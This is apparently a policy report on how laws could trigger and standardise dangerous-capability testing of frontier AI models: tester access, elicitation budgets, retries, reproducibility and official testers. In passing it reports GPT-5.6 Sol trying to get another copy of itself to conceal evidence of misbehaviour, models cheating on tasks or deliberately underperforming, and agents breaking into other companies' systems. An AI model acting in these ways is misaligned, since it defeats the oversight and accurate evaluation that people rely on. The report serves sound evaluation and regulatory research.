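Outside testers had good access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026, but they still could not reach a firm result. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. METR estimated that the model could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It published its findings on 26 June, and the model went on public sale on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. Those 13 days would barely have allowed a second evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion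 about risk that relied on non-public material.

A law could give testers a right to the access that OpenAI granted voluntarily. The Commission's enforcement powers already include demanding access to models and ordering recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators (summary by the Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Code makes exceptions for models already shown to be as safe as an earlier one and for developers who cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because there are so few qualified testers, developers may use the second exception often.

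### Internal use

A company can put a new model to work on its own code and research weeks or months before customers get it. Duties that begin at release come too late for anything the model does in that time. Before METR reported, OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company had recorded incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. It also warned that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not settle whether it had, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

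European rules cover this period only in part. The Code of Practice applies to models a developer is building or using as well as those it sells, and the lighter tests continue throughout. But the full assessment is due "at least before placing the model on the market", so internal use can begin without one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research concluding that the AI Act applies to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, and adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would work for those systems.

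A capability trigger could cover internal use if the law defined when that use begins. One option is when a developer first lets the model change the company's code, direct training runs or work without a person approving each step. Access logs would record the date, so an inspector could check it later. Requiring a full test before that point would delay the company's research by a week or two for each model, and developers would surely object. As a compromise, the law could allow limited, closely monitored use during the test.

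### Capability gained after release

A released model can become more capable through better tools, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) or more running time. The Code of Practice requires a developer to review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The developer must also carry out the full risk process before a significant update to an existing model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But these kinds of gain need different rules, because different people cause them and they leave different evidence.

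Better tools can make a model much more capable without any change to the model itself. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. With a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2 percent. Anyone can publish such a scaffold, so a rule that requires re-testing only when the developer changes something would miss the improvement. Re-testing at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, with the best tools available at the time would catch most of these gains.

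Fine-tuning is a distinct event, so a law can require a new test when it happens. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the final text of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The compute threshold was probably too high. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about one percent of pre-training compute in most cases, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, those shares come to 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, both below the threshold. A better rule would depend on the purpose of the new training, requiring a test whenever it adds material on a dangerous subject or removes safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, others can fine-tune the model without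 telling anyone, so testers should fine-tune a copy before release.

Longer running time is harder to regulate because it needs no new training or software. Testers could measure a model at several spending levels, such as $10, $100 and $1,000 a task, and record the highest level at which it stayed below the capability threshold. A new test would be due when the developer offered customers more running time than that amount bought during the test, or when prices fell. If the price of computation dropped tenfold, $1,000 would buy as much computation as $10,000 did at the time of the test, and nobody would have tested the model with that much.

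### Compute first, then capability

These timing problems are a reason to prefer a two-stage law like the one Transformer proposed, which would use compute to select models for testing and the test results to set developers' duties. Heim and Koessler recommend the same design. They add that a law could also require precautions based on compute alone, as long as it lets developers drop any that later prove unnecessary.

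Suppose the filter is 10²⁶ operations and a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶. Before training starts, the developer notifies the regulator and prepares strong security for the weights. It tests checkpoints during training, and a high score brings the full evaluation forward. After post-training, an outside team tests the model before the developer uses it widely. If the result is below the capability threshold, the developer can relax the precautions. If it is above, the developer must keep them and cannot sell the model until it has added stronger safeguards and the outside team has tested them.

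This design gives the regulator notice before training and makes testing compulsory above the filter, but the law would still need a rule for unclear results. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below a 24-hour threshold on METR's lowest estimate and far above it on the highest. METR eventually judged the model not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. If precautions stay in place until a test clears the model, the developer has a reason to help testers reach a clear answer, but if they lapse without a clear finding of danger, the developer benefits from unclear results.

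Capable models trained with little compute remain the largest gap. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of general capability falls about sixfold a year, faster than the rate used in the first section. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in roughly 15 months. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to fiftyfold, and it leaves out distilled models.

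A regulator could lower the filter each year after a tested model first crosses the capability threshold. But across that range, the right figure one year later could be anywhere from 2 × 10¹² trillion to 10¹⁴ trillion operations. The Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold helps only if someone notices the model. Government testers could look for such models by testing a sample of strong small ones soon after release. That would be early enough for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can still cut off access, but too late for one whose weights are already public.

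## What must a tester do to find a model's full ability?

A model's test score depends partly on how the model was tested. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the longest hacking task that a recent model could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The estimate was around 40 minutes when the model could use 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and around 4 hours when it could use 50 million. If a legal threshold were set at 2 hours, a tester using the smaller budget would place this model below it and a tester using the larger budget would place it above, even if both ran their tests correctly.

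The token budget is only one of the choices a tester makes. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, so a tester's effort can affect performance as much as the difference in compute between the two thresholds.

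### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

Small changes in a prompt can make a model fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 leading models in which AI agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a connection timeout, but failed when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. It does not give the size of the drop. METR believes that wording also affects how often a model cheats on a task. Since METR normally counts cheating as failure, a tester could lower a model's score by phrasing the task in a way that makes cheating more likely.

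The effect of the scaffold seems to have shrunk. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40 percent over a minimal one, but the gap later narrowed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models than with METR's default scaffolds. One of those scaffolds, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. However, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found some tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can beat a general one.

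The choice of scaffold affects token use much more than pass rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens to solve a task with an efficient scaffold and 40 million with a wasteful one. It succeeds with either if the tester sets no token limit, but under a limit of 10 million it fails with the wasteful scaffold and looks less capable than it is.

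Tools matter most where a task requires looking things up or running software. With web search and biology software, models in UK AISI's tests could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), but they struggled to complete the whole design. UK AISI gave the models tools in both versions of this test, so its results do not show how much the tools helped.

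Internet access is a harder choice because a model may use it to search for the benchmark's answers, but a real attacker would have it too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises testers to switch it off unless the task needs it, so that the model can't look up the answers. Testers can instead leave it on and check the record of each run for copied answers, but this takes more staff time.

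### Tokens and running time

The best measurements concern the token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that UK AISI and the company Irregular each ran on private hacking tasks. Models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. Models solved about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

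Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings. If each adds the same amount, roughly 5.4 points, the model would pass a 20 percent threshold at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would report that the model was below the threshold.

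In later tests on public benchmarks, UK AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running the code it has written. A law that set one budget for every subject would therefore waste money on some tests and end others too early.

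Low token budgets also hide the abilities that matter most, because a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and can use billions on one that takes weeks. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

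For now, a large developer can easily afford this testing. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Running 100 such tasks ten times each would cost around $10,000.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on one try, its chance of succeeding at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The same model would miss a 50 percent threshold if given one try but pass it if given four.

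Developers give their models different numbers of tries. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic reported results over 5 tries in a virology test, OpenAI over 12 in hacking tests, and Google DeepMind over 10 to 50 in cybersecurity tests. The table shows how the same model's score on the same task would change with these numbers of tries.

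| Success on one try | At least once in 5 | At least once in 12 | At least once in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 93% | Over 99% |

The formula applies to one task at a time, and testers can go wrong by applying it to an average score. Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a set of ten tasks because it always solves two of them and never solves the other eight. Ten tries at each task would still give 20 percent. Real models also solve some tasks only some of the time. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More tries could raise its score on those tasks from about half to about two thirds, but no higher. A tester therefore has to repeat each task and record each task's results separately.

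The figure the law should use depends on the attacker. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can retry as often as they can pay for and can check each attack by running it, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success. An intruder in a well-defended network may get only one try before the defenders respond. A novice who asks a model for laboratory instructions can get ten versions but may have no way to tell which one works. In both these cases, the single-try figure is closer to the danger.

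Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a try and a 20 percent success rate, one success costs $50 on average. The cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. If an attacker can retry, this measure is closer to what a legislator wants to know than the success rate is.

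### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Measurements of how fine-tuning affects dangerous-capability scores are hard to find. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that it had used specially trained versions of GPT-5 in its tests but did not say which tests, so outsiders cannot work out what the extra training added. The nearest public evidence concerns a developer's further work on a model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview and that only the newer one completed both of the institute's simulated networks.

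Safeguards lower a model's score when they make it refuse questions. If a model refuses 40 percent of a test's questions and gets 75 percent of the others right, it scores 45 percent, though it would score about 75 percent if it answered them all. Developers can avoid this by giving testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anthropic has reported using helpful-only versions in its weapons tests.

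A test with safeguards on is still useful, but it measures both the model's ability and how well the safeguards hold. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, and weaknesses in every system it tested. A duty to protect a model's weights should depend on the score without safeguards, because a thief could remove the safeguards. A decision about selling access through the developer's own servers can consider both scores.

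### METR's procedure

METR, for example, makes these choices in order when it tests models on long software tasks. If a model's weights are public, staff first look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the private test data. They then try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as the model misreading the format of a tool's output.

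Once METR's testers have settled the set-up, they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. They then check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. They use the six runs to estimate how often the model succeeds on a single try, so METR's figure does not measure the chance that an attacker with six tries succeeds at least once.

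Keeping the tuning tasks separate from the scoring tasks prevents a tester from tuning the set-up to the particular tasks that produce the final score. The International Network, a group of government bodies from ten members including the EU, Britain and the United States, calls such tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the rest for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. METR does the reverse, with a small set for tuning and a large one for scoring. More tuning tasks help a tester find the best set-up, while more scoring tasks reduce random error. The Network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a law should probably require only that the sets stay separate, without setting percentages.

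### What a low score proves

One success, once reviewers have ruled out cheating, proves that the model can do the task. A failure may only mean that the prompt was poor, the budget ran out, the software had a fault, the model refused or deliberately underperformed, or the tester had bad luck. Hosting companies also sometimes run a model in a degraded form to save money, which can lower its score without the tester noticing. A finding that a model lacks an ability is therefore only as reliable as the effort that went into testing for it.

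This matters for a law because the developer usually wants a low score, careless testing makes one more likely, and outsiders often cannot tell how careful the testing was. The Future of Life Institute compared the disclosures of eight developers in November 2025, and five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) said nothing about elicitation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

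Courts and regulators can accept a result above the threshold even if the test was poor, as long as the successes were real, but a result below it should come with the test conditions, for example "below the threshold with safeguards off, 50 million tokens and ten tries per task".

### The guidance in force

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, released draft guidance on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff. According to the Princeton comment, the draft has four principles for designing a test: comparability, resemblance to real use, control of costs, and "performance optimization", which is NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict, because giving every model the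 same prompt makes the scores comparable but may not bring out any model's best performance.

In July 2026 the International Network built on the NIST draft and offered a way to handle that conflict. It advises that testers always score answers in the same way, but that how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. They should also report reasoning effort, number of attempts, hosting company, and whether safeguards were on. The guidance sets no minimum level of effort. It also excludes studies of uplift and tests of safeguards, and leaves the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents, although these are the tests closest to the harms legislators fear.

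The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, developers commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in their full risk assessments. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study, and match the scaffolds and tools customers will use with it. Testing teams should get the version with the fewest safeguards, adequate time, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests, two to four times METR's usual minimum. It lists fine-tuning, scaffolds and running time as possible methods but sets no figure for any of them.

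### Three legal standards of effort

A law could require testers to use the best known method, match the effort a specified attacker could make, or use a fixed reference set-up. Each requirement would lead to different disputes in court.

The best-known-method standard is the main one in the EU Code. It keeps up with the field without anyone amending the law, but developers and regulators could disagree about which method was best on the day of the test. Suppose a developer reports 40 percent using a simple scaffold, the threshold is 50, and the regulator's expert gets 55 with a specialised one. The developer could cite METR's finding that the companies' own products did no better than its default scaffolds, and the regulator could cite Gundlach and colleagues on specialist scaffolds. A judge would have to choose between two experts, and the law would at least need to bar evidence from methods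 published after the test. The standard also has no clear stopping point if scores keep rising with every doubling of the budget. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows, and this might eventually provide a stopping point.

A standard that specifies the attacker ties the test to the harm. The law might describe a person with $1,000, no specialist training and access to public tools. At $10 a run, that person can afford 100 tries. If the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, and the attacker can retry and recognise success, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. A developer might argue in court that $1,000 is too much or that a novice could not set up the scaffold. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* offers some evidence on the second point. It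 reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The choice of attacker would remain a political judgement, and a legislature should make it openly instead of leaving it to the tester.

With a fixed reference set-up, most disputes would be about whether the developer followed the instructions, which a court can settle from logs. NIST has suggested that benchmark designers standardise AI agents' tools and restrictions so that different testers' results are comparable. UK AISI uses a fixed set-up, with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, to track progress over time. It acknowledges that this set-up understates what models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

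The understatement is large. For the most capable models, UK AISI's estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The threshold would also become more lenient each year without anyone changing the law, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. A regulator who revised the set-up to correct this would invite a challenge from any developer whose model passed under the old version and failed under the new one. Developers might also object that the scaffold suits a competitor's model better than their own, or secretly train their models to do badly in it.

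The named attacker is the best basis for deciding whether stricter duties apply, because it justifies the amount of effort and sets a limit on it. The other two standards can support it. Every developer could start with the same reference set-up, which would make models comparable, and then double the token budget until the score reached the threshold or the attacker's money ran out. The developer would have to use any better method that was public on the day of the test and within the attacker's means. If the score was still rising when testing stopped, the regulator would know that an attacker with more money could get further, and could ask for the next doubling before clearing the model.

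## Would two competent testers get the same result?

Two laboratories can follow the same standard of effort and still report different scores for the same model. In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same method, equipment and staff over a short period. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories, each with its own staff and equipment, measure the same thing. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, repeated weighings on it won't reveal the error, but comparing it with another scale can. Reproducibility matters more in a dispute over a legal trigger because the developer and the regulator will usually rely on different laboratories.

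Scores can differ because of chance in the model's answers, the choice of tasks, the graders, the software environment, the version of the model, or the company that hosts it. Repeating a test averages out chance but doesn't correct for a lenient grader or a missing file, because those faults affect every run.

### How much chance matters

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Testers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers still vary, for example because hosting companies process requests in batches.

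Suppose a law sets its threshold at 50 percent on a certain kind of task, and a model would succeed on 55 percent of all such tasks. A tester draws 200 independent tasks and runs each one once. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 percentage points with p = 0.55 and n = 200. The threshold is 5 points below the true rate, or about 1.4 standard errors, so the model will score below 50 percent about 8 percent of the time. If two laboratories each draw their own 200 tasks, they have a 14 percent chance of putting the model on opposite sides of the threshold, even if neither makes a mistake.

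This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were 40 groups of five near-copies, and the model solved either all or none of each group, the test would provide only as much information as 40 independent tasks, and the standard error would be almost 8 points.

Repeating each task makes a score only a little more precise. A model might always solve a third of the tasks, never solve another third, and solve the rest half the time, which is roughly the pattern METR found for GPT-5 on longer tasks. For such a model, running each of 200 tasks ten times instead of once cuts the standard error only from 3.5 to 3.0 percentage points, because most of the error comes from which tasks happen to be on the list. If both laboratories use the same list, their scores will agree closely, but both may be wrong by the same amount.

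### A margin for error

A law can allow for chance by moving the score at which the duty begins. If the duty begins near 56 percent, which is 1.64 standard errors above 50, it would apply to a model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent only about one time in twenty. If it begins near 44 percent, it would fail to apply to the same model about one time in twenty. The table shows how likely the duty is to apply at each threshold, with 200 independent tasks.

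| True success rate | Bar at 44% | Bar at 50% | Bar at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 45% | 61% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| 55% | Over 99% | 92% | 39% |
| 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 88% |

Either bar would misclassify some models about six times in ten. The higher bar, which protects the developer, would let a model with a true rate of 55 percent escape the duty that often, and the lower bar, which protects the public, would impose the duty on a model at 45 percent, which the legislature meant to leave alone. Lengthening the test to 800 tasks would halve the standard error and bring the two bars closer together, to about 47 and 53 percent.

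### Who should bear the error

If a statute specifies only "50 percent", a tester, an official or a judge must make this choice, and may do so after seeing the result. A legislature can make it beforehand, as in drink-driving law. In England and Wales a driver gives two breath samples, and the court must by statute use the lower reading. The legal limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but police have long chosen not to prosecute drivers with readings below 40. Both rules favour the driver, who risks losing their licence and getting a criminal record.

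For AI, the choice of bar should depend on the duty it triggers. If a score above the bar only means more testing or tighter security, the lower bar makes sense, because a false alarm means the developer loses some weeks and some money, while a missed model could do serious harm. The higher bar is fairer for an order that takes a model off the market, where a false alarm does much more damage.

A low bar catches models below the threshold the legislature chose, and developers would object to that. The legislature could get the same effect by lowering the threshold itself, but then nobody could tell how much of the threshold was a judgement about danger and how much was an allowance for error, or how far to move it when the tests improved.

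Scores between the two bars could lead to a second test by another laboratory, on new tasks, with precautions in place until the result is in. The law would also have to count every completed test. A developer whose model has a true rate of 55 percent has about a one-in-three chance of at least one score below 50 percent in five tests, and would prefer to submit that one.

### What happened when governments tested the same model

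The margin above covers only error due to chance. Government institutes have run joint tests since 2024, which give some idea of how much other sources add.

In the pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published in November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in Britain's and 96.4 percent in the American one. The teams then shared their code and read the records together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted the final answer from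 its text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

That 6.3-point correction is larger than the safety margin calculated above, and extra runs would not have revealed the fault behind it. The British and American teams had reported errors of only about half a point. The standard deviation between the three institutes' scores was about 3.4 points before the correction and about 0.9 after it. If laboratories' scores varied by 3.4 points on the 200-task test, the developer-friendly bar would have to rise from 56 to about 58 percent. Even with 10,000 tasks, the bar would have to stay near 56 percent, because a longer test does not reduce the differences between laboratories. Three institutes are too few for a firm estimate of this variation, and the arithmetic problems they used are much easier to score than hacking tasks.

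The institutes also tried SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, and deliberately used different prompts. The American team, which had the model reason before answering and spent more time tuning its instructions, got 82.7 on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy. Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3. If the threshold had been 80, only the American result would have put the model above it.

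Singapore, Japan and Britain led another exercise in February 2025, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) designed to compare results across languages and to compare AI graders with human graders. The largest exercise tested AI agents later that year. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts.

One part tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran the tests and institutes in several countries graded the results in nine languages, so we can learn more from this part about grading than about running a test. Two AI graders disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. More runs would not have averaged out these errors, because the AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans. If an agent began a malicious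 task and then stopped to ask a question, humans marked it as a failure, while an AI grader might pass it because the agent had not finished.

The humans did not always agree either. They differed over whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some marked unclear cases as impossible to assess while others gave a verdict anyway. The report's Canadian contributors put one model's pass rate in English at 57 percent, while its French contributors put it at 60 percent. A legal test should therefore use tasks that software can check where possible, such as retrieving a hidden string from a computer. When people have to judge the answers, they need written rules with examples, and at least two graders should mark each answer separately.

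In the other part, which covered hacking, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models ten times on each of 119 tasks from two public benchmarks. After a shared baseline, each institute varied different settings, so the exercise measured sensitivity to settings more than differences between institutes. On the easier benchmark, one model had mixed results on 57 percent of the tasks and the other on 49 percent. Uncertainty fell over the first five runs and then levelled off.

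Faults in the software environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 percent of one model's failed runs and 13 percent of the other's. In one task, the instructions told the agent to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that an ordinary browser could reach. A keyword search produces some false alarms, and a better model might have worked around these faults, but they can only have lowered the scores. The write-up also contains mistakes. In the statistical analysis, higher temperature hurt Model E and not Model F, but the closing summary reports the opposite.

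In June 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a smaller exercise on agents that leak data during ordinary work. The whole network had agreed on principles of reproducibility and transparency in February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Its next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The published exercises give good evidence about why testers disagree, but little about how much they would disagree on a frontier model's ability to help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack.

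### When a developer and an outsider disagree

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 the following April and got about 10 percent. On tests of a few hundred problems, that gap is about four times what chance would normally produce. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model before releasing it, so the two scores were for different systems and both may have been correct.

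The choice of hosting company can also change a model's score. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on competition mathematics through several hosts. The model scored about 93 percent on many of them but 80 percent on Microsoft's Azure, where older software did not apply the setting for the highest reasoning effort.

The International Network's guidance advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published score and to investigate large gaps. That would have caught the Azure problem. But it could bias a test of dangerous abilities, where the developer usually reports a low score. If a tester looks for mistakes only when its own score is higher, the corrections will move its results towards the developer's. It would be safer to choose the checks before the test and run them whatever the score. The guidance also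 describes preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they start testing the model.

A court would need records to work out which of two conflicting scores to trust. The guidance tells testers to keep the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code, all settings, and full logs of what the model and any AI grader did. A law could bar both developers and regulators from relying on a score without those records.

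### The institutes as official testers

A law could avoid conflicting results by naming one official tester. NIST has taken this approach for ordinary AI tasks. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme in which NIST tests every model itself, with the same metrics and with data that no developer has trained on, and publishes the results. This makes scores comparable, but it leaves nobody to catch the tester's mistakes. Singapore's institute found its fault only because two others had run the same test.

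The government testers available in late 2026 differ mainly in their legal powers and in how much they publish.

| Tester | Legal basis | Access to models | Published methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No testing statute | By agreement with developers | Software, protocols and many results; some tasks private |
| CAISI | Agreements with developers | Before and after release | Guidance, but no recent evaluation reports |
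| National Security Agency (NSA) | Executive Order 14409, voluntary for developers | Up to 30 days before release to selected partners | Classified benchmark |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Can demand it | General requirements in the Code of Practice |

UK AISI has the strongest technical record of the four. It tests hacking, biology and safeguards, and outsiders can run its testing software. But it cannot compel developers to hand over their models, so a company that expected a result above a legal threshold could decline to submit its next one.

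CAISI has a wide remit and few resources. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) says the center assesses models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological uses. Developers give it access under memoranda of understanding, and it shares its results with them confidentially. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing reports on the models it tests. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Center for Data Innovation has proposed letting CAISI write the legal definition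 of a frontier model, but that would require a better-funded and more independent body.

The United States also has a newer, classified benchmark of hacking ability, set up by Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. This check would take time, but it is the closest a classified test could get to being repeated by a second laboratory.

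The executive order creates no licensing or approval requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). In August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

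Only the EU AI Office has firm legal powers. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covers such cases.

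The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is enough to check a few models closely, but probably not every model above the compute threshold. The unit has run hacking tests in a joint exercise, and Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts with skills the unit lacks. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers do not have to disclose their decisions about what counted as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. Without that information, the office could repeat a developer's test exactly and still not know why the developer designed it that way.

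No single body combines UK AISI's openness and experience with the AI Office's legal powers. The AI Office is the closest to being an official tester because it already has legal authority, which is harder to add than staff and published methods.

### How other fields certify their laboratories

Laws on vehicle emissions and forensic chemistry rely on measurements from many laboratories. They can do so partly because of accreditation, in which an outside body inspects a laboratory and certifies that it is competent to run particular tests. The usual standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires laboratories to validate their methods, estimate their measurement uncertainty and compare their results with those of other laboratories.

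Round-robin tests compare the results that different laboratories get. An organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which measure them without knowing the others' results. The organiser then scores each laboratory by dividing the distance between its result and the agreed value by the spread the organiser considers normal. Under a common rule, a score of 2 or less is acceptable, and a score of 3 or more means the laboratory must find out what went wrong. Emissions laboratories do something similar by passing the same car from one site to the next.

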